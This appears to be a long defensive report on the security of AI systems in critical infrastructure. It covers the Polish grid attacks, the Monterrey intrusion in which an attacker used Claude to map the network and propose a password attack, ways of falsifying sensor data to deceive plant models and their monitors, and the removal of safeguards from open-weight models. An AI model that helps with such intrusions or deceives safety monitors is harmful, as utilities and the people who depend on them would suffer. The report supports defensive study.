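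A model may also be worth attacking when an intruder can reach the data but not the machinery. Someone who has broken into a utility's office network may be able to edit maintenance records but not send commands to controllers. If a maintenance model learns from those records, changing them gives the intruder some influence over which pumps get repaired. This influence becomes more useful as the plant acts more on its models' recommendations.

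### What intruders did in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data in Poland. They attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, describes how they got in.

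Every affected wind and solar farm had a remote-access device that was exposed to the internet and accepted a password alone, without multi-factor authentication. Much of the equipment behind it still had default passwords. The attackers logged in, corrupted the software on controllers and deleted system files. The farms lost contact with the grid company but kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

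Small differences in basic security mattered. At some sites, the attackers failed to break the non-default passwords on the control computers and left those computers undamaged.

ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* reports that the attackers were believed to have Russian government backing. If so, a group that could probably have carried out a sophisticated attack on a model exploited default passwords instead. That fits the practitioners' view that attackers take the easiest route.

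The attack on the large heat plant gives some support to the opposite view. Suspicious activity there began in March 2025, and the intruders took a particular interest in the industrial control systems. In December, intruders tried to wipe computers across the organisation, but security software that monitors the behaviour of individual computers detected and blocked the attempt. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible for the activity in spring and in December. Still, patient intruders do exist, and they have a reason to learn how to deceive detectors that can block their attacks.

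Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened at a second, smaller heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to one of the wind farms. The attackers crossed from there through a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with both sites. A controller at the heat plant was reachable from that network and had a default administrator password. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, but staff restored them quickly enough that customers kept their heat and power.

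Other operators that rely on network boundaries could be exposed to the same crossing. CERT Polska had not seen this route used in an attack before, but it found that the misconfiguration behind it was common in Poland. It now advises plants to treat such private networks as untrusted.

After the first report, CISA published guidance on a weakness that would also help someone deceive a model. According to ITPro, CISA warned that many older industrial protocols do not check who sent a message or whether anyone has changed it, so an intruder can impersonate a device or alter a message on its way to the equipment. The attacks in the evasion studies require much the same ability. Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than twenty years, but cost and complexity have kept many plants from adopting them. Adopting them would make both ordinary sabotage and sensor falsification harder.

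### Other intrusions in 2026

In January 2026, an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated with Gambit Security and describes the investigation in *AI in the Breach*. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse stolen data.

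The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the network, Claude found a server that connected the office to the plant's control systems, identified it as important, and suggested trying to get in through its login page. The automated attempts to guess the password failed, and Dragos saw no further sign that the intruder had reached the plant.

The attacks on US water utilities that began in July also involved exposed controllers. Investigators did not report in any of these cases that anyone had poisoned or deceived an operator's AI, though the attacker in Monterrey used AI as a tool.

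Incident databases can blur that distinction. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records the Monterrey attack as an AI incident because the hackers used AI. A count of "AI incidents" in the water sector would include it, although it doesn't show how often attackers target a utility's models. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, requires similar care because it lists researchers' demonstrations alongside real incidents. NIST's catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also includes real cases, but these involve online services such as Gmail's spam filter, which outsiders can reach much more easily than a pump model.

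### What the lack of confirmed cases can show

The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence that attackers have not often used AI models to cause large, visible failures, since investigators look closely at blackouts and contaminated water and would probably have found such attacks by now. It is much weaker evidence about small or slow attacks, which may never lead to an investigation.

Operators can easily misread even an obvious attack, as happened at the second Polish heat plant. A contractor was doing maintenance when the turbine stopped, so the company assumed the contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. By then, staff had reset the controllers to restart the plant, which erased the controllers' logs, and the attackers had disabled the device they had used to get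 in.

If the failure were a maintenance model's missed warning about one worn pump, rather than a stopped turbine, the operator would probably attribute it to ordinary model error, and would usually be right. The operator could check for tampering only if it had kept the model's inputs and a copy of the training data.

If 1,000 plants used AI models for a year, would certainly have noticed and reported any attack on them, and reported none, the true rate is probably below 0.3% a year. This follows from a standard statistical rule that the 95% upper limit is about 3/n when there are no cases among n observations. If operators would recognise and report only a share q of attacks, the limit becomes 3/(qn). With one attack in 20 recognised and reported, the limit is 6% a year. Nobody has published good figures for n or q, so the range of plausible rates is wide.

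Asking practitioners avoids some of these problems, though the best-known work predates the current generation of AI. Apruzzese and colleagues, who wrote that real attackers don't compute gradients, based their 2023 argument on three industry case studies and a review of research papers, not on a survey. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 industrial practitioners about attacks on machine learning in 2023, and 271 in a study published in 2024. The later study found that the six most-researched kinds of attack could all apply to systems in real use, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information they could seldom get. Neither survey was specifically about infrastructure, and people can report only the attacks they have noticed.

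Newer evidence from practitioners is mostly opinion. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and security companies. It describes AI-enabled threats to OT as "no longer hypothetical" and emphasises the threat of attackers using AI to find weaknesses and reach controllers. Its 18 recommendations to the US government cover basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defence and recovery from disruption. Roundtables are a good way to learn what worries people who run plants, but they cannot show how often attacks happen.

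### How AI makes access cheaper

Until recently, unusual equipment gave plants some protection, because an attacker might have had to spend weeks studying a controller that only a few sites used and could not reuse the work elsewhere. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says this effort might now take "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. That sounds like a figure of speech, and most of the people Alspach interviewed sell security services. Dragos gives firmer evidence from Monterrey, where the AI identified the link to the plant within hours of entering the office network, which normally takes people much longer.

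Dragos also found that the AI relied on publicly known techniques and brought no new ability to attack industrial equipment. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief, made a similar point to Alspach, saying that AI lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers. Small utilities that attackers once overlooked as too obscure may now be worth attacking.

Models have improved considerably since the Monterrey break-in. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2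 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to respond to alarms.
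- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.

Zero Energy also represents the office network of a research company, with no pumps or controllers. AISI has a separate industrial simulation called Cooling Tower. Earlier in 2026, an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

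Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he added, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A utility with one technician has no security team to evade, and at $168 a run, an attacker could target 100 such utilities once each for about $17,000.

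The safeguards may not hold attackers back for long either. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. It has since measured a smaller gap, but warns that this gap may not predict how quickly open models will match the most recent advances.

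Haigh advises organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours, and disconnect old equipment that nobody can patch or monitor. The last two steps are hard for a plant whose controllers are fifteen years old and must keep running. The plant may be able to disconnect a controller from outside networks, but it would then lose the controller data that its AI models need.

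Easier access makes attacks on models more likely, but it also makes plain sabotage easier. Suppose intruders reach the control data of 20 out of 1,000 utilities each year, and 2% of them try to deceive a model. That would be one attempt every two and a half years. If AI triples the number of break-ins, there would be slightly more than one attempt a year, along with about 59 intrusions that don't involve deceiving a model. The operator's first priority should still be to prevent the break-in.

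The one-in-50 share could also rise. Intruders' poor understanding of an unfamiliar process was once a serious obstacle to producing believable false readings, and AI can help them understand it. If operators replace their default passwords and come to rely on AI to catch whoever still gets in, intruders will also have more reason to deceive the AI.

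## Do failsafes and human oversight contain a model that has failed?

A plant can often contain a failed model if a simpler system that does not rely on the same readings limits what the model can do. People are a less dependable safeguard. Control-room staff can catch a bad maintenance recommendation that waits a day for approval, but not a bad pump command that takes effect in two seconds. Few industrial operators are confident that they could run their plants by hand for more than two days.

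### Limits on what the model can reach

The simplest safeguard is to give the model no way to act. If it can read the historian but not change any settings, its mistakes affect the pumps only when a person acts on them. Models with more authority need more safeguards. The December 2025 principles from CISA and ASD's ACSC cover some of these in more detail than others:

| Safeguard | What the agencies advise | What can still go wrong |
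|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Used in their example of a maintenance model, not set as a general rule | Staff follow a wrong recommendation |
| Data pushed out of the plant | One-way transfers through audited holding areas, with no standing access back in | False readings leave the plant along with true ones |
| Limits on commands | Safe operating bounds for equipment, and little active control without a person involved | Damage within the bounds |
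| Return to non-AI control | Thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI's outputs fall below safety or performance limits | Nobody notices that the outputs are bad |
| Separate safety systems | No explicit rule, though operators should add AI failures to their safety procedures | The AI and the safety system share a sensor or a network |

The agencies leave the operator to set the thresholds, and the operator faces the same trade-off between missed failures and false alarms as with a drift detector.

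A data diode enforces one-way transfer in hardware, because it has no physical path for a return signal. In a July 2026 guide to isolating plants, ASD's ACSC (2026) and its partners warn that a badly deployed diode can drop handshakes, the replies that computers exchange to set up and confirm a transfer. A model outside the plant could then work from incomplete data.

Many operators already give AI more than read-only access. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed industrial companies about AI in 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 26% of AI deployments in operation could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could. These systems typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's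 equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. An operator who does not know that a model can write to a controller is unlikely to have limited what it writes.

Michael Hoffman's SANS report recommends putting checks between the AI and the controller. These checks should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, and flag anything outside the normal range. A person should approve changes that affect safety.

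### How runtime assurance works

A fixed limit on each command works well for a chlorine dose, because the dose itself is the danger. It works less well when a process takes time to respond. For such processes, engineers can use runtime assurance, which checks an untrusted controller's commands while the plant is running. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, combines an AI controller, a simple trusted controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. At each time step:

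1. The AI controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the process safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.

The safety mechanism is meant to limit the AI controller's authority without requiring engineers to verify the controller fully, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers do not have to verify the mechanism again each time the main controller changes. This helps when a model needs regular retraining.

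The third step is important because a system can be within its limits and still be unable to avoid breaching them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

Suppose a pump fills a pressure vessel that must stay at or below 8 bar. The pump cannot stop instantly. Let p be the pressure, v the rate at which it is rising in bar per second, and a the most by which the trusted controller can reduce that rate each second. If the trusted controller takes over now, the pressure will peak at:

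p + v² / (2a)

Suppose a = 0.1, the pressure is 6.6 bar and rising by 0.4 bar per second, and the AI proposes to continue at that rate. After one second the pressure would be 7.0 bar, and the trusted controller could then limit the peak to 7.0 + 0.16/0.2 = 7.8 bar, so the monitor allows the command.

At 7.0 bar, the AI proposes the same rate again. If the monitor allowed it, the pressure would be 7.4 bar a second later, and the lowest achievable peak would then be 8.2 bar. The monitor therefore hands over immediately, and the pressure peaks at 7.8 bar. A cruder guard that waited for the gauge to read 8 bar would have let the pressure reach 8.8 bar.

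The monitor's prediction depends on an accurate description of the pump. If wear reduces a to 0.07 and nobody updates the monitor, a takeover at 7.0 bar leads to a peak of about 8.1 bar. Drift in the plant can therefore undermine the monitor as well as the AI, so engineers need to leave a margin below the true limit and measure the pump's response periodically.

### Damage below the cap

A guard that caps pressure at 8 bar does not prevent other kinds of damage, such as wear from repeated pressure changes. Suppose a fitting on the vessel can withstand 100,000 pressure cycles and normally goes through 20 a day, so it lasts nearly 14 years. If the AI moves the pressure between 5 and 7 bar once a minute, the fitting goes through 1,440 cycles a day and wears out in about 69 days, even though every command stays within the guard's limit.

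Hoffman's cap on the speed of change helps little here. If the pressure can change by no more than 0.05 bar per second, each swing up and back takes 80 seconds, and the fitting lasts 93 days instead of 69. A daily limit on the number of reversals would protect the fitting much better, but engineers have to think of this kind of damage before they can set such a limit. The timing attack that Pasikhani and colleagues tested did this kind of damage.

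The guard can cause wear too. If it returns control to the AI as soon as the pressure is safe, the AI may push towards the limit again, and the pump will keep switching between two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out actuators, the parts that move valves and other equipment. A latched guard avoids the problem by leaving the trusted controller in charge until some separate condition is met, such as an engineer's review. The plant then goes without the AI's efficiency for longer, which is usually a minor loss.

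An upper limit also does not prevent low pressure. An AI that stopped the pump would satisfy the 8-bar rule while the town's supply failed. The engineers could add a lower limit, but they would then have to verify that the trusted controller can respect both.

### When the model and the guard share a sensor

Engineers estimate the value of a second safeguard by asking how often both would fail on the same demand, meaning an occasion when the process needs protection. Suppose the AI gives a dangerous command on one demand in 100, and the guard fails to stop a dangerous command on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together on:

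1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 of demands

A plant with 1,000 demands a year would expect one joint failure a century.

Now suppose the AI and the guard read the same pressure gauge, and that the gauge reads far too low on one demand in 10,000. The AI raises the pressure because it looks low, and the guard approves for the same reason. Joint failures rise to about 11 in 100,000 demands, or roughly one every nine years. Making the guard ten times more reliable would only reduce that to 10.1 in 100,000, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the gauge. The operator would gain much more by giving the guard its own gauge on a separate connection.

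The calculation is worse for deliberate tampering, because an attacker does not falsify the gauge at random, on one demand in 10,000. The guard may add no protection while the attacker keeps the reading low. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves for a model of mobile-network control that a monitor can guarantee safety without needless interruptions only if enough of its measurements are trustworthy.

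Using different equipment reduces the overlap, as with paired turbidity meters, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about algorithms. A mechanical relief valve reduces the overlap further because the pressure itself pushes the valve open, so a falsified gauge reading has no effect on it.

Electronic safety systems need protection of their own, because a safety system on a network that attackers can reach is only partly separate from the equipment it protects. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malware, later named Triton, on the plant's safety controllers.

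### What functional-safety standards say

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) outlines IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers identify situations that could injure or kill people and assess how dangerous each one is. For the most dangerous, they must use additional methods to avoid systematic errors, such as design mistakes. They must also show that the probability of random faults, such as a failed component, stays below a permitted maximum.

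AI fits badly into this scheme because a model's mistakes are mostly systematic. A deterministic model that gets one pattern of readings wrong will get it wrong every time. The "one in 100" failure rate in the earlier example therefore holds only for a particular mix of demands, and an attacker who controls the readings can choose a pattern that makes the model fail. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little guidance on this. It lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the upper three of its four safety levels, but it was written before modern neural networks came into wide use.

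ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) deals with AI directly. It covers the relevant properties, risk factors, methods and constraints, as *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. It considers AI used inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The pump guard belongs to the last group, which is the easiest to certify because the safety function contains no AI. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide them.

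Carmakers have more specific guidance than plant operators. ISO/PAS 8800 assigns safety requirements to the AI system itself and works alongside the two main road-vehicle safety standards, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). For plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn only that AI may not meet the rigorous safety standards that infrastructure requires.

### A guard that has worked in service

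The best-known runtime assurance system in use, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, keeps F-16 fighter jets from flying into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another jet, called for a recovery three times. During the third call, the system levelled the wings and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

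Hobbs and colleagues attribute much of its acceptance to restraint. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also chose one simple manoeuvre that pilots already knew from training. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Control-room staff may well do the same to a plant guard that often overrules an AI that is working correctly.

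The F-16 system is strong evidence that a simple monitor can rescue a complicated machine when its main controller fails. But the main controller was a pilot, and nobody was falsifying the aircraft's instruments. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes two working implementations with learned components. Nobody appears to have published results from a working water or power plant where such a monitor contained a failed or manipulated AI model.

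Unlike an aircraft in flight, a plant can stop, so the pump's guard can respond to a lost pressure reading by slowing the pump. The F-16 system must not intervene when one of its supporting systems fails, because it might make matters worse.

### Can staff catch what the guard misses?

CISA and ASD's ACSC want people involved in critical decisions, but their advice depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, staff can put those recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies are more cautious about AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it.

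In the pump example, pressure rising at 0.4 bar per second goes from 7.0 to 8.0 bar in 2.5 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, work out what is wrong and respond in that time, so a machine has to check the individual commands. An engineer can still decide where to set the cap and whether to let the AI resume control.

People can also miss errors when they have plenty of time. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an automated aid that was usually right. Those participants were more likely than people without the aid to miss events that it did not flag. Some also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, so trained control-room staff might do better, but the result is still a reason not to count a person's approval as an independent check. If the person sees only the AI's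 recommendation and the readings behind it, a falsified sensor can mislead the model, the guard and the person.

Too many alarms can also overwhelm staff. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two control-room staff faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. No AI was involved, but a detector that often raised false alarms would add to the load on staff in such an emergency. The agencies list alarm errors, over-reliance and loss of manual skills among the risks of AI in plants, although they cite no studies of how common these are.

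An operator can make human review more useful by limiting it to unusual adjustments. Staff who must approve 200 routine adjustments a day will probably stop reading them. If they see only the two or three that fall outside the normal range, alongside a reading from an independent sensor, they have a realistic chance of spotting a mistake.

### How long could a plant run by hand?

The last fallback is to run the plant without the AI, and perhaps without its central control system. In another 2026 survey, SANS asked 696 industrial practitioners whether they could run critical processes safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that 15% said they fully could, 34% said they partially could, and 40% did not know.

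This was a harder test than losing an AI model alone, because the plant in the question had also lost its central supervisory system. A plant that switches off a faulty model can normally return to conventional automation. The figures are therefore most relevant to an attack that disables both the model and the supervisory system, or to a plant whose conventional controls have fallen out of use since the AI was installed.

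Security leaders in a smaller SANS sample were much more optimistic. All expected their plants to keep running if the office network were fully compromised, 62% by relying temporarily on manual controls. Yet plant managers and front-line staff, who would have to work the valves, were required to attend only 58% of their emergency exercises. An earlier survey described by the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for reduced or manual running. That may still be consistent with the 15%, because a plan may cover only a few hours.

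Only a few people have much of the necessary knowledge. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. Shankar Somasundaram of the security company Asimily told Help Net Security about plants that had a backup of a controller but no longer employed the engineer who knew why it was configured as it was. Staff could restore the settings but could not confirm that they were still correct.

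AI could make this dependence worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that a third of respondents were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages. This may be unavoidable for a utility that cannot recruit, but if it replaces a retiring technician with AI, it loses the person who could have taken over when the AI failed.

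Regular practice seems to help organisations recover faster. Among those that test their resilience plans every year and fully include industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to test. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends routinely testing failsafes, backups, standby systems and manual operation.

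### Running in isolation

In May 2026, CISA's CI Fortify guidance asked operators to prepare for much longer disruptions. Operators should assume that, in a conflict, telecommunications, internet, vendor and other outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the plant's network. They should be able to run vital systems safely in isolation "for weeks to months", as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and should practise moving to manual control in case isolation fails. CISA modelled its guidance on Australia's *CI Fortify* (ASD's ACSC, 2025), which sets a target of three months.

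Local controllers can keep running during isolation, so staff do not have to work every valve by hand. However, the plant loses anything that depends on an outside connection, including a cloud-hosted AI model. The July 2026 guide gives the example of an electricity company that disconnects in five stages, starting with remote workers' access. At the third stage, it cuts all links between the plant and its other networks, so a model in the cloud or on the office network would stop receiving readings.

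A model that runs inside the plant may still rely on the office network for user logins, accurate time or data storage. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only some may miss these dependencies. They accept that full physical isolation may be impractical for operators with widely scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. They say these operators should focus on protecting the connections they have to keep.

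In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, objects that isolation is not enough if an attacker is already inside. His company sells products for controlling access within networks, but his point is sound, and CISA's own planning assumption supports it. The article also reports CISA's advice to prepare for recovery as well as isolation. A poisoned model on a plant controller would also keep running after the plant was isolated. The isolation plan therefore needs to state which local models staff will switch off, and what will replace them until someone has checked them.

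## Is voluntary guidance enough, or are binding rules needed?

Neither voluntary guidance nor binding rules have much of a track record yet. The European Union has binding rules for some infrastructure AI but has postponed them until at least December 2027. In the US, binding AI rules cover federal agencies, while most private operators get voluntary guidance. The best evidence so far comes from how US agencies responded to a binding deadline and to an official template for assessing risk.

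### The case for each

Voluntary guidance is quicker to write than binding rules. Between November 2023 and April 2026, security agencies published joint guidance on developing AI, deploying it, protecting its data, using it in industrial plants and introducing AI agents. A legislature could hardly have passed a law on each in that time. Guidance is also easier to adapt to a sector or a small operator. A utility with one technician can start with the few measures that matter most, whereas a legal duty to document everything might take up the time the technician needs to change default passwords.

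The case for binding rules is that the organisations that most need the advice are often the least likely to follow it. A vendor that tests its pump model against attacks has costs that a rival can avoid, and few buyers can tell which product is safer. Much of the harm from a failure also falls on the households that lose their water rather than on the utility. A rule that applied to every vendor would remove the price advantage of skipping these tests. It could also give small utilities protections they lack the power to negotiate.

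### Which infrastructure AI the EU covers

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the providers, or makers, of high-risk systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include using AI as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission consulted on draft guidelines for this category until 23 June 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that AI counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure and the operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same product could therefore be high-risk at a large waterworks but not at a small one.

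The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI pressure sensors; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown; guarding a site with cameras or radar | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of likely outages; watching the network for intruders |
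| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; spotting heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic without changing the signals; predicting maintenance |

Predictive models, the most common kind in infrastructure, are mostly in the right-hand column. A pump model would probably be there too, because the Commission treats predictive maintenance as one precaution among several. But the draft guidelines also count detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting them could directly damage the infrastructure, so a supplier could argue for either column.

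The line between high-risk and other systems is also unclear for the grid. Anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but the Commission excludes anomaly detection that only flags data for a person to check. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, even though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability.

These exclusions depend on something else catching the AI's mistakes. They are reasonable where an independent safety system does this, but less reasonable where the only check is a person who sees the same falsified readings. Excluding cybersecurity tools leaves a bigger gap, because an intruder has more reason to deceive an intrusion detector than to deceive a demand forecast.

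The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives more weight to the provider's intentions. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience do not qualify. However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies, whatever its provider calls it.

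### What providers will have to do

Under Article 15, providers must design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

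The duty of consistent performance covers drift as well as attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model can also change its own future inputs. For example, if a maintenance model determines which pumps a crew inspects, it also determines which pumps supply data for the next training run. Providers of systems that keep learning must deal with these feedback loops.

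A provider can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on digital products, if its declaration of conformity covers them. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

If a utility builds its own high-risk system around a vendor's model, the utility becomes the provider. The vendor must then agree in writing to supply the information and technical access that the utility needs to comply. The July amendment added fines for breaking this duty. Small utilities benefit from this rule being binding, but only if their AI falls within the high-risk class.

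After a sale, the provider has to monitor how the system performs in use. This makes sense because one plant rarely has enough data to detect a decline. Suppose a supplier declares that its model predicts 60% of pump failures, but at a utility with 20 failures a year it predicts only 8. Even if the declared figure were correct, chance would produce a result that poor about 6% of the time. If the supplier pooled the results of ten such utilities and found that the model had predicted 80 of 200 failures, it could practically rule out chance. Because of the exclusions, however, a supplier of pump models would probably have no legal duty to do this monitoring.

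The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. The July amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

### The delay and the missing standards

EU governments approved the amendment on 29 June 2026 (Pala, 2026). It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in the infrastructure category, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

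Many systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider sells one unit of a stand-alone system before December 2027, it can keep selling that system without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Plants keep equipment for decades, so this exemption could last a long time. It also gives providers a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would improve security. It is not clear whether retraining a system's AI model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include those at a municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

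The standards matter because the Act sets no figures. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, such as assigning a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

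The draft most relevant to poisoning and adversarial inputs is a cybersecurity standard for AI, which went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026 and is not yet harmonised (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026). The German standards body DIN (2026) says the draft provides objective criteria for judging whether a security measure is adequate. If it succeeds, auditors will have firmer criteria than the word "appropriate".

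After a standard is published, the European Commission must still review it before listing it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The draft also covers AI in general, so it may not suit plants. CISA and ASD's ACSC have found that current AI standards are mostly designed for IT, and a law that relies on such standards has the same gap.

### US rules for operators

No US law sets AI security requirements for private infrastructure operators as a whole, but some sectors have binding cybersecurity rules that also affect AI. Companies that run the bulk power grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards or risk fines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes these standards, and a federal regulator approves them. They cover areas such as access, patches, supplier risks and software changes. They were not designed for machine learning, so a company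 might keep perfect records of its software versions while a retrained model behaves quite differently under the same version number.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has issued binding cybersecurity directives to pipeline and rail companies since 2021. Water has weaker rules. Binding rules help only if they survive legal challenges, and an attempt to introduce one for water systems did not. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the requirement that October after three states and two water industry associations challenged it in court.

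### Binding duties on federal agencies

The US government sets binding rules on AI for its own agencies. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It applies to a federal agency that runs a dam or screens travellers, for example, but not to a private utility.

The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it performs safety-critical functions in infrastructure or traffic control. A system is still high-impact if a human oversees it, whereas under the EU's draft examples a human check can help justify excluding a system.

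Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency can send it queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review an assessment of its effects, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

Once the system is running, the agency must monitor changes in the system, its data and how people use it, which should reveal some kinds of drift. It must train staff who use the system, provide suitable human oversight and, "when practicable", include a failsafe. It must also offer human review, where appropriate, to people affected by AI-based decisions, and collect feedback from users and the public. None of these requirements covers poisoning or adversarial inputs by name, so an agency could satisfy them with tests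 that don't simulate an attack.

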